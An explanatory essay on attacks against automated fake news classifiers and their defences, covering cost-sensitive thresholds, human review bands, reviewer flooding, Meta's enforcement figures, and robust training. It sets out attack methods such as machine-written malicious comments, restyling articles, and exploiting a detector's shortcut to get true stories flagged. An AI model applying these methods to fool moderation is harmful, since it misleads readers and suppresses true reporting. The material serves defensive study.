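The promotion attacks are easy to notice if the platform checks a sample of the stories it passed. The demotion attacks barely change the total number of wrong flags, and an ordinary busy news day could easily change it by more. But if one wrong flag does more harm than about 1.9 missed fakes, the demotion attacks do more damage overall.

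Demoters may also target the stories that matter most. Suppose the 49,000 ordinary wrong flags fall on stories that would have had 200 readers each, while demoters choose stories that would have had 50,000 each. The ordinary errors then affect 9.8 million readings and the attacks 23.3 million. The attacks cause fewer than 1% of the wrong flags but account for about 70% of the affected readings. Promoters can also concentrate on a few important fakes, so a count of errors can understate the effect of either attack.

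### Costs that depend on the story

A platform can't protect these stories if it uses the same two costs for everything. It can instead set the costs for each story, as in Elkan's card payment example, where the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of that payment. In a 2001 note, *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, Elkan describes work with Zadrozny on problems where costs differ between examples and the system has to estimate them as well as the probabilities.

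For news, the costs should depend at least on a story's reach and urgency. Reach alone doesn't move the threshold. If ten times as many people will see a story, both errors may cost ten times as much, and the ratio stays the same. Urgency and subject can change the ratio. Here are two invented stories about a town's water supply:

| Story | Harm if true but flagged | Harm if false but passed | Cost of wrong flag and missed fake | Threshold |
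|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water is contaminated | people drink it | people buy bottled water for nothing | 9 and 1 | 0.9 |
| The water is safe again | people buy bottled water for nothing | people drink contaminated water | 1 and 9 | 0.1 |

A hoaxer who knew about this policy would write hoaxes as warnings to benefit from the higher threshold. False warnings can also do serious harm. Przybyła and colleagues imagine a foreign actor who spreads panic with a headline about radioactive dust from a fire at a Ukrainian power plant, and note that similar messages circulated in Poland in 2020. For a story like that, both errors are dangerous and no threshold is safe, which is a good reason to have a person review it.

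### Sending uncertain stories to people

Suppose a missed fake costs 10, a wrong flag costs 20 and a human review costs 2. If reviewers always get the answer right, the platform has three choices for each story:

- pass it, at an expected cost of 10p
- flag it, at an expected cost of 20(1 − p)
- send it to a reviewer, at a cost of 2

Passing is cheaper than review when p is below 0.2, and flagging is cheaper when p is above 0.9. Everything in between should go to people. Without reviewers, the threshold would be 20/30, or about 0.67. In general the band runs from

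review cost / c_FN to 1 − review cost / c_FP

Reach matters here even though it didn't affect the single threshold, because a review costs about the same however many people will see the story:

| Reach | Cost of missed fake | Cost of wrong flag | Stories to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of normal | 2.5 | 5 | none (single threshold of 0.67) |
| normal | 10 | 20 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| twice normal | 20 | 40 | 0.1 to 0.95 |
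| ten times normal | 100 | 200 | 0.02 to 0.99 |

The band makes both attacks harder at once, which moving a single threshold couldn't do. These are the distances, in logits, for the fake story that scores 0.95 and the real one that scores 0.10:

| Attacker's result | Fake at 0.95 | Real at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label with a single threshold of 0.67 | 2.25 | 2.89 |
| Wrong label with the band, without any review | 4.33 | 4.39 |
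| A place in the review queue | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Przybyła and colleagues' attack lowered the propaganda sentence's score from 0.948 to about 0.453. At that score, the sentence would have passed under the single threshold but gone to a reviewer with the band.

But an attacker can easily get a story into the review queue, and the delay partly helps either the promoter or the demoter. If the platform shows waiting stories as usual, a promoter's hoax reaches an audience until somebody reviews it, while ranking them lower lets a demoter suppress a true story without getting it labelled fake. Meta has used the second approach for posts that its classifier predicts are misinformation. A platform could instead rank a waiting story lower only when a day's delay would do little harm if the story turned out to be true.

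### Flooding the reviewers

Attackers can also send more stories to the review queue than reviewers can check. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 stories a day and normally receive 900. An attacker who adds 600 a day makes the backlog grow by 500 a day, so after four days a new story waits two days for review. The cost of a review now includes that wait. If the cost rises from 2 to 4, the band shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.8, and at about 6.7 the band disappears. Flooding can therefore push the platform back to a single threshold, where both attacks are easier.

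Computer security teams already struggle with too many alerts. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) cites a figure that 64% of teams feel overwhelmed by false positives, and reports that analysts often ignore alerts, turn off detection rules or pass the work to colleagues. Much of this overload is unintentional. Researchers call a deliberate attempt to cause it an "informational denial-of-service" attack, a term that appears in the title of *RADAMS* (2021). Attackers could do the same to news reviewers, although checking an article's claims probably takes longer than dismissing a routine security alert.

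When the review queue is full, the platform has to decide which stories to check first. It could reasonably start with those that have the most readers, but *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) warns that attackers can adapt to fixed priority rules. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) gives the example of a system that investigates only attacks on high-value targets, which leaves attackers free to go after moderate ones. On a news platform, they could target many local newspapers instead of one national story. Assigning some reviewers to randomly chosen stories would make this riskier for attackers, but the stories that look most important would wait longer for review.

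### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025 Meta decided to accept more misses to reduce wrongful removals. It would use automated filters mainly for illegal and severe violations, wait for a user report before acting on many others, and require more confidence before removing a post. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*.

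Meta had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the changes halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

Fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean better decisions, because a platform that removes half as much with the same accuracy also makes half as many mistakes. Meta did remove less across a range of policies. A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct, which Meta began to publish worldwide in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was then above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community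 Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This is better than the estimate for December 2024, but the figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of removal.

To see what Meta missed, the closest measure is prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, but violent and graphic content on Facebook became more common:

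| Period | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | changes in how reviewers labelled the samples |
| End of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | events in the world |

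The early increase fits the trade-off Zuckerberg described. The later figures can't show how much the higher thresholds contributed, because Meta changed its measurements and the news changed too.

All of this concerns posts that break Meta's general rules, so it is weak evidence of how often the company misjudges news, and even weaker evidence about attacks. Meta acknowledges in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that adversarial attacks can temporarily increase wrongful removals, but a small attack on important stories would hardly affect precision. In the million-story example, the demotion attacks alone would lower the precision of the flags from 26.9% to 26.7%. Meta estimates precision from samples that people check, and its *Precision* page (2025) illustrates the uncertainty with a range one percentage point wide, which is too wide to reveal a change of 0.2 points. Precision also leaves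 out the fakes that a platform never flagged.

The higher thresholds should make demotion attacks harder, but waiting for user reports gives more influence to people who file false ones. Meta has also begun using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rules. This works much like the lower edge of a review band and saves reviewers' time, but a promoter who could get a false story past the language model would avoid human review.

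### Appeals

If a publisher can quickly get a wrong flag reversed, the flag does less harm and the platform can use a lower threshold. Suppose, as before, that a wrong flag does 20 units of harm and a missed fake does 10. If every wrongly flagged publisher appeals and the appeals undo 80% of the harm, the harm from a wrong flag falls to 4 and the threshold falls from 0.67 to about 0.29. For breaking news, an appeal might undo only 10% of the harm, because most readers would have stopped following the story by then. The threshold should then be about 0.64, almost the same as without appeals.

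Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or ranks it lower because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules generally has to tell the person who posted it why, and whether it used automated means. That person has at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the appeal entirely to software. They can also go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

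However, a newspaper may not hear about a wrong flag if the flagged post was a reader's link to its article. Someone who reported a post as illegal can also appeal if the platform leaves it up, but much fake news is legal, so the Act helps less with missed fakes than with wrong flags.

Attackers can use appeals too. A hoaxer can contest every correct flag and take up reviewers' time. If someone often files clearly unfounded complaints, the Act requires platforms to warn them and then suspend the handling of their complaints. A similar rule for reports of illegal content should limit mass reporting. Both rules work better against someone using one account than against someone using hundreds.

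Outside Europe, Meta also lets people appeal most removals, except in cases of extreme safety concerns. Appeals and restored posts both fell in early 2025. Either fewer mistakes or fewer removals could explain the drop.

### Choosing a threshold against an opponent who reacts

So far the attackers have had fixed flip rates, but real attackers respond to whatever threshold a platform chooses. Game theory studies such situations by working out each side's best response to the other. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) applied it to a spam filter. The attacker disguised spam with as little effort as possible, and gave up if the effort outweighed the value of getting the message through. The filter accounted for this by estimating, for each message, how likely a spammer was to have produced exactly that text by altering ordinary spam.

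They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, with an attacker who could add up to 20 words to each spam message. A missed spam message carried a penalty of 1, while the penalty for blocking a legitimate message varied:

| Penalty for a wrong block | Ordinary filter, no attack | Ordinary filter, attacked | Filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 missed, 2 wrongly blocked | 481 missed, 2 wrongly blocked | 93 missed, 0 wrongly blocked |
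| 100 | 124 missed, 1 wrongly blocked | 481 missed, 1 wrongly blocked | 123 missed, 0 wrongly blocked |
| 1,000 | 165 missed, 1 wrongly blocked | 481 missed, 1 wrongly blocked | 164 missed, 0 wrongly blocked |

Correct decisions also earned a reward of 1, so these penalties correspond to thresholds of about 0.85, 0.98 and 0.998. The attack got every spam message past the ordinary filter at all three thresholds, so switching between them could not have helped. A new filter designed to account for the attack restored the original performance. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the new filter did less well but still cut the misses from 408 to 164 at the lowest penalty.

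The results depend on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, and that the attacker knows how the filter works but doesn't realise the filter will adapt. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other in the word-adding test, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that helped spam get through in one round became suspicious in the next, then useful again.

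For news, the biggest problem is the assumption that the attacker can alter only malicious messages. The filter wrongly blocked fewer messages partly because of this assumption. A spammer would have disguised real spam, so a message that looked like undisguised spam was more likely to be legitimate. That reasoning fails if someone is also trying to get true stories flagged. Such an attacker might even add material that makes a true story look like a disguised hoax, and a classifier designed to catch only disguised hoaxes could then flag it.

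Later work dropped some of these assumptions but often still considered attacks in only one direction. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio have the attacker and defender choose at the same time, while ordinary users' behavior stays fixed. In their model, the attacker keeps the immediate reward from an attack even if the defender catches it, much as a hoaxer still reaches the people who read a story before its removal. They find that the defender should choose at random among several thresholds, because an attacker can stop just short of a single fixed one.

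Randomizing the threshold can also help against both attacks. Suppose a platform randomly assigns a threshold of 0.5 to half of its stories and 0.8 to the rest, without revealing which. To be sure of success, a promoter has to lower the fake story's score from 0.95 to below 0.5, and a demoter has to raise the real story's score from 0.10 to 0.8. These are shifts of 2.94 and 3.58 logits, compared with 2.25 and 2.89 for a fixed threshold of 0.67. However, a hoaxer who posts ten copies of a story gets ten chances at the higher threshold unless the platform uses the same threshold for every copy. It would also be hard to explain to a newspaper that its article lost readers because of a randomly chosen threshold, whereas choosing stories at random for human review would be easier to defend.

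Another approach is to ask what the people affected by a classifier want. Much of this research began with loans and university admissions, where every applicant wants to be accepted. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) still uses that assumption, so manipulation can cause only one kind of error. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) allows for people who want the correct label, as an honest newspaper does. If the newspaper knows what a classifier looks for, it can make its true stories easier to recognise, but publishing that information would also help hoaxers.

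Knowing what attackers want can also let a platform defend its classifier with less loss of accuracy. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) found that an image classifier prepared for every possible error was 79.8% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 93.1% for one with no such preparation. They recommend defending only against errors that an attacker would plausibly want, but warn that a wrong guess leaves the classifier exposed. Their images had ten possible labels, so there were many errors to rule out. A fake news classifier with only "real" and "fake" labels can make just two errors, so a platform that rules one out stops defending against either promotion or demotion altogether.

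*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) studies linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, when each item can have a preference of any strength for either label. If only attackers are at work, pushing every fake towards "real" and every real story towards "fake", a computer can find the best such classifier efficiently. With arbitrary preferences, which could include those of honest publishers, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. A platform could still look for a good approximate answer. However, the model gives each item only one preference, whereas a newspaper may want its report recognised as true while someone else tries to get the same report flagged.

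## Training, filtering and testing that protect both labels

Besides choosing its threshold carefully, a platform can train a classifier whose scores change less under attack, or remove the attacker's material before it reaches the classifier. Some of the strongest guarantees come from spam and malware detection, but researchers in those fields usually assume that attackers only want to evade detection.

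### Guarantees for one label

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a malware detector that nobody can evade by adding things to a malicious program. It describes each program by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program deletes a certain file. The detector is monotonic, which means that changing a feature from 0 to 1 can raise its output but never lower it. If x and x′ are two such lists, and every feature in x′ is at least as high as in x, then

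f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where f is 1 for malware and 0 for a harmless program. If f(x) = 1, f(x′) must also be 1, so a program that the detector catches stays caught however many features its author adds. This suits malware, because an author can easily add a pointless file operation but may break the program by removing one it needs. Microsoft reports that attackers routinely stuff clean features into malware, which doesn't work against a monotonic model.

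The protection somewhat reduces accuracy. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary one. Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either detector flagged it. One such pair caught 73% of malware, including 56% that no added feature could hide.

The inequality doesn't protect harmless programs from being flagged, because if f(x) = 0, f(x′) can be either 0 or 1. Incer and colleagues accept this because they see less incentive to get harmless programs flagged. But some people do want true stories flagged, and a monotonic news classifier would not prevent that. Combining two detectors as Incer and colleagues did would make this worse, since a demoter would have to fool only one detector, while a promoter would have to fool both.

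Only a classifier that ignores comments can guarantee that adding them will never change a story's label in either direction. Any set of comments is an addition to a story with none, so under this guarantee the story would always keep the label it had without comments.

A weaker guarantee is possible if the classifier limits how much each comment counts. Suppose each comment gets one vote, 14 of 20 comments look innocent and 6 look suspicious, and a tie counts as fake. An attacker must then add eight suspicious comments to get the story flagged, however extreme those comments are. The same kind of limit gives some protection against passing a fake story as real.

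### Why a convex classifier protects only one side

Defending against an attacker who can also remove or alter features requires a different method. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) guarantee that small changes of any kind can't move an input out of one "sensitive" class. They list fake news detection among the problems where attackers want only false negatives, so the sensitive class here would be fake news.

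Their classifier calculates a convex function g, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, and chooses the sensitive class when g is above 0. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so with a single input x and a change δ,

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + g′(x)δ

If g(x) = x² − 1, then at x = 3 its value is 8 and its slope is 6, so an attacker who moves x by less than 8/6, or about 1.33, can't change the label. The true distance to the boundary, where g = 0, is 2, so the guarantee is correct but conservative.

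At x = 0, g is −1 and the story counts as real. The tangent there is flat, but g still rises to 0 at x = 1, and any further increase in x changes the label to fake. The tangent gives a lower bound on the score but no upper bound, so the method can't rule out demotion.

A function that curves downwards would have a ceiling but no floor. Only a straight line has both, so a linear classifier gets both guarantees, but it may be too simple for news. Other methods, such as randomized smoothing, can protect any class. Randomized smoothing needs far more computing because it typically classifies thousands of randomly altered copies of each input.

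Pfrommer and colleagues also point out that a classifier will always choose the sensitive class if its threshold is moved far enough. If fake is the sensitive class, no attack could get a fake story past such a classifier, but every real story would be wrongly flagged. They therefore compare classifiers at a threshold where accuracy is equal for both classes. Their experiments used malware and images, and it isn't obvious how a guaranteed distance between numbers would apply to changes in words or comments.

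### Weighting each kind of flip

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, let the defender decide how much each kind of flip matters. With two labels, their training loss becomes

ordinary loss + α × [average over fake stories of log(1 + C_P e^(−J)) + average over real stories of log(1 + C_D e^(−J))]

C_P is the penalty for a successful promotion, C_D is the penalty for a successful demotion, and α sets the weight of robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. J is a lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds the wrong label's under any change up to a fixed size. If J is positive, no such change can flip the label.

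When J is 0, the penalty is 0.69 for a cost of 1 and 1.61 for a cost of 4, so training puts more weight on preventing the flip with the higher cost. Keeping the two averages separate stops the more common class from dominating. Setting C_D to 0 defends against promotion only, and for news neither cost should be zero. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) interprets a zero cost to mean that attackers have no significant incentive to cause that error.

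Zhang and Evans substantially reduced the errors they had marked as harmful while keeping about the same overall accuracy. They tested this on small images of digits and objects, with limits on how much each pixel could change, so the results are better evidence for the principle than for how well it would work on news.

### Training on restyled articles

Adversarial training means showing a classifier attacked examples together with their correct labels. It gives no guarantee, but researchers have tried it on news.

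SheepDog, a detector that Wu and colleagues developed to resist changes of style, trains on three versions of every article, real or fake: the original and two rewrites by a language model, one in the tone of a reliable source and one in the tone of an unreliable source. Training penalises SheepDog if its predictions for the rewrites differ from its prediction for the original. Restyling both classes matters because, if only the fakes had polished versions, a classifier could learn to treat polish as a sign of fakery, much as detectors trained only on machine-written fakes learned to flag machine-written true news as fake.

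These are the F1 scores on original and restyled test articles. RoBERTa is the language model that SheepDog starts from:

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |
| SheepDog trained without restyled articles | not given → 76.7 | not given → 71.0 | not given → 53.3 |

Nearly all of SheepDog's protection comes from the restyled articles. SheepDog also learns to predict why a fake article is fake, for example because it lacks credible sources, but removing that part lowers the score by less than one point.

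Wu and colleagues don't give scores for each label, but one comparison suggests that real stories benefited. On LUN, switching the real stories from one tabloid's style to another's changed RoBERTa's F1 by 16 points and SheepDog's by only 2.3. But Tahmasebi and colleagues later found that SheepDog labelled just 7% of real GossipCop stories correctly after a neutral rewrite. Training on both labels evidently doesn't guarantee that both stay protected when someone else does the rewriting.

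Like SheepDog, AdStyle (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add restyled articles to the training data, so it needs the same check on each label.

### Training on malicious comments

CogniDir, the 2026 system from Tong and colleagues, trains on comments that distort facts, use faulty logic or appeal to emotion. After each round of training, it measures how well it copes with each type and then adjusts the mix for the next round. If a is its accuracy on one type and q is its typical confidence in the correct label, that type's vulnerability score is

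s = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

and the type's share of the next round's malicious comments is

(s + 1) / (sum of s + 1 over the three types)

At the start of training, accuracy was 0.82 for distorted facts, 0.69 for faulty logic and 0.59 for emotion. If the confidences were 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, the scores would be 0.49, 0.64 and 0.69, and the shares would be 31%, 34% and 35%. CogniDir uses six malicious comments per story, so each type would still get two after rounding.

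The mix would change only if the difference in vulnerability were much larger, so it is surprising that F1 on Weibo16 fell from 0.945 to 0.821 when Tong and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers. Something else about the comparison may explain part of the drop, and the adaptive mix may matter less than this result suggests.

Overall, robust training recovered most of the F1 that CogniDir lost under attack on Weibo16. Its F1 was 0.955 without an attack, 0.792 under attack, and 0.945 on the same attacked stories after the training. The same kind of training raised GenFEND from 0.58 to 0.87 but dEFEND only from 0.73 to 0.75.

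Tong and colleagues report F1 for each label after training. They also give it for a version without the generated training comments, whose overall score matches that of the untrained detector under attack. Each label's F1 mixes missed fakes with wrong flags, but the two scores and the number of stories in each class are enough to estimate the errors separately. For Weibo16, with 70 fake and 112 real stories, this gives:

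| Measure under attack | Before robust training | After robust training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for fake stories | 0.754 | 0.933 |
| F1 for real stories | 0.830 | 0.957 |
| Estimated missed fakes | 20% | 5% |
| Estimated wrong flags | 20% | 5% |

Both labels therefore seem to have recovered on Weibo16. The same calculation fails for Weibo20, where the scores after training imply about 129 correctly labelled fakes, but the test set has only 119 fakes. Either the scores or the stated size must be slightly off. Tong and colleagues don't report flip rates by direction after training, which would show more directly whether both labels recovered.

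CogniDir's training groups comments only by type, so good results on emotional comments that promote fake stories could mask poor results on emotional comments that demote real ones. A small change would fix this: splitting each type by target label would give six groups, and the training could then concentrate on the group where the classifier does worst.

### When training and test comments look alike

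A classifier can also do well by recognising how a particular language model writes. When Qwen-32B wrote both the training and the test comments, CogniDir's F1 on RumourEval-19 was higher under attack (0.924) than without an attack (0.822). An attack shouldn't improve a classifier, so Tong and colleagues suspect that CogniDir had learned features of Qwen's writing. When three models wrote the comments, its F1 under attack was 0.812.

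Such a shortcut could plausibly reveal the correct label, because every malicious comment in these tests was meant to support the wrong one. A classifier that recognised a malicious comment praising a story could conclude that the story was fake. A real attacker could then get a true report flagged by posting obviously artificial praise under it. This demotion attack would work because of the defence, though nobody seems to have tested it.

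Mixing three generators makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't rule it out, because the training and test comments both came from all three. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully test comments from unfamiliar language models or from real malicious users. A stronger test would keep at least one generator out of training.

### What filters remove

A platform can also try to delete malicious comments before the classifier reads them. Le and colleagues tested a filter that removed comments with more than one suspicious spelling or too little connection to the article's topic. The filter greatly weakened two older attacks that alter characters or words, but it worked poorly against MALCOM, whose comments had fewer apparent misspellings than real ones. The spelling check also removed about a third of the real comments.

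They also trained a detector to recognise MALCOM's comments from 91 features of their language. It was about 68% accurate, and they estimate that it would remove around 70% of MALCOM's comments and 30% of those written by people. Even with this filter, they estimate that MALCOM could succeed up to about 80% of the time if, before filtering, it had posted as many comments as everyone else combined.

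Whether a filter helps depends on both numbers. If a classifier averages its comments, an attacker needs more of them in proportion to the number of honest ones. A filter that keeps a share h of honest comments and a share g of malicious ones therefore multiplies the number an attacker has to post by

h / g

For the detector, this ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, so an attacker would need about 2.3 times as many comments as with no filter. If the spelling check kept two-thirds of honest comments and all of MALCOM's, the attacker would need a third fewer than with no filter.

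Even this assumes that the filter removes honest comments at random. A reader who recognises an old photograph may comment that it shows a flood in another country ten years ago, and a topic filter could easily treat that comment as irrelevant. Suppose a hoax has ten honest comments. Four expose the photograph and each score 0.9 for suspicion, while the other six each score 0.3. The average is 0.54, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the hoax. If the filter deletes two of the four comments that expose the photograph, the average falls to 0.45 and the hoax passes, even though nobody has attacked the classifier.

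A spelling filter can also remove useful comments on a true story. Witnesses who confirm the story may write hurriedly or in a second language, so the filter would remove their comments before it removed a fluent machine-written denial.

Malicious comments are also likely to be rare. If 100 out of 10,000 comments are malicious, a detector with these error rates removes 70 of them along with 2,970 honest ones. A platform could avoid silencing people by leaving all the comments visible and hiding the suspicious ones only from the classifier, but the classifier would still lose the information in the honest comments hidden from it.

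### Signals that outsiders can't easily change

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes using only features that attackers find hard to change, as an alternative to monotonic classification. Unlike a monotonic rule, this protects both labels. For news, such features could include the age of a commenter's account or the outlet that published a story.

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts, one using account information such as account age and follower counts, and the other using text. Given a random bot and a random human, the account classifier ranked the bot as more suspicious 98% of the time, compared with 83% for the text classifier. When the bots' posts were changed to look more like people's, the text classifier became less accurate and the account classifier was unaffected.

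The bot accounts were about 1,400 days old on average and the human accounts about 2,400, so a genuine newcomer could easily look suspicious. The account classifier also did slightly worse on the least active accounts. Attackers can buy old accounts, and paid verification has made a verified badge less informative since the data was collected in 2017 and 2018. Knowing that an account is a bot doesn't show whether the story it commented on is true.

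A publisher's record is harder for a commenter to change. Suppose one in 1,000 stories from an established outlet is false, compared with one in ten from outlets the platform doesn't know. Both publish a story with wording and comments that are 20 times as common among fake stories as among real ones:

| Publisher | Odds of fake from its record | Odds after the other evidence | Probability of fake |
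|---|---|---|---|
| Established outlet | 1 to 999 | 20 to 999 | 2% |
| Unknown outlet | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | 69% |

If an attacker's comments make a true story look false, a classifier that relies on the publisher's record will pass the story from an established outlet but flag it from an unknown one. If the evidence against the story is genuine, the classifier will still pass the established outlet's error. Relying on a publisher's record therefore shifts the risk of demotion onto small outlets and gives people promoting false claims a reason to get them into large ones.

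Incer and colleagues faced a similar problem with digital signatures, which show who issued a program. They trusted only signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the data, then checked the list by hand. Under that rule, a news outlet that publishes one investigation a week would wait almost two years to be trusted. A newspaper would also lose that trust after a single false story, although even careful newspapers make mistakes.

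A classifier can favour familiar outlets without an explicit rule to do so. None of the outlets in LUN's test articles appear in its training articles, and Wu and colleagues think this is why ordinary detectors did much worse than SheepDog even before an attack. The ordinary detectors had apparently learned how particular outlets write. One compromise is to use a publisher's record to decide which stories need human review, so that stories aren't flagged mainly because their outlet is unknown.

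### A test for both attacks

Wei and colleagues list evaluation that accounts for an attacker's budget as an open challenge. A useful test would give promoters and demoters the same budget, such as three added comments each. Both should also have the same access to the classifier, number of attempts and knowledge of the defence. Evaluators should report results separately for attacks by publishers and attacks by outsiders. Reviewers should check that promoted stories are still false and demoted ones still true.

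Tests should report the promotion and demotion flip rates as their main results, each with a confidence interval. If 8 of 16 correctly labelled fake stories flip, the rate is 50%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 28% to 72%. With 200 flips out of 400, it runs from 45% to 55%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 50% requires nearly 400 correctly labelled stories of each kind. The Weibo16, Weibo20 and RumourEval-19 test sets all have far fewer.

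Testers can measure flip rates on equal numbers of fake and real stories, then calculate the effects at a realistic base rate. Suppose 2% of 10,000 stories are fake and a classifier catches 180 of the 200 fakes before an attack. A new defence lowers the promotion flip rate from 40% to 10%, but raises wrong flags on unattacked real stories from 1% to 2%. Even if promoters attack all 180 fakes, the defence stops only 54 more from passing as real, while wrongly flagging another 98 real stories. On a balanced test set, the same defence would stop many more fakes than the number of extra real stories it wrongly flags.

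A single threshold can also make a comparison misleading. Here are two invented defences, with all errors counted while both attacks are under way:

| Threshold | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% missed, 20% wrongly flagged | 18% missed, 9% wrongly flagged |
| 0.5 | 20% missed, 11% wrongly flagged | 26% missed, 4% wrongly flagged |

Classifier B at a threshold of 0.3 misses fewer fakes and flags fewer true stories than classifier A at 0.5. Comparing them only at 0.5 would hide this, because at that threshold A misses fewer fakes and B flags fewer true stories. Test results should therefore include both error rates at several thresholds, with and without attacks.

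The test stories should also be newer than the training stories. Incer and colleagues trained their monotonic malware detector on data from before late March 2013. On the programs that came next, it caught 57% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless programs. On programs from June 2014, without retraining, it caught 44% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4.6% of harmless programs.
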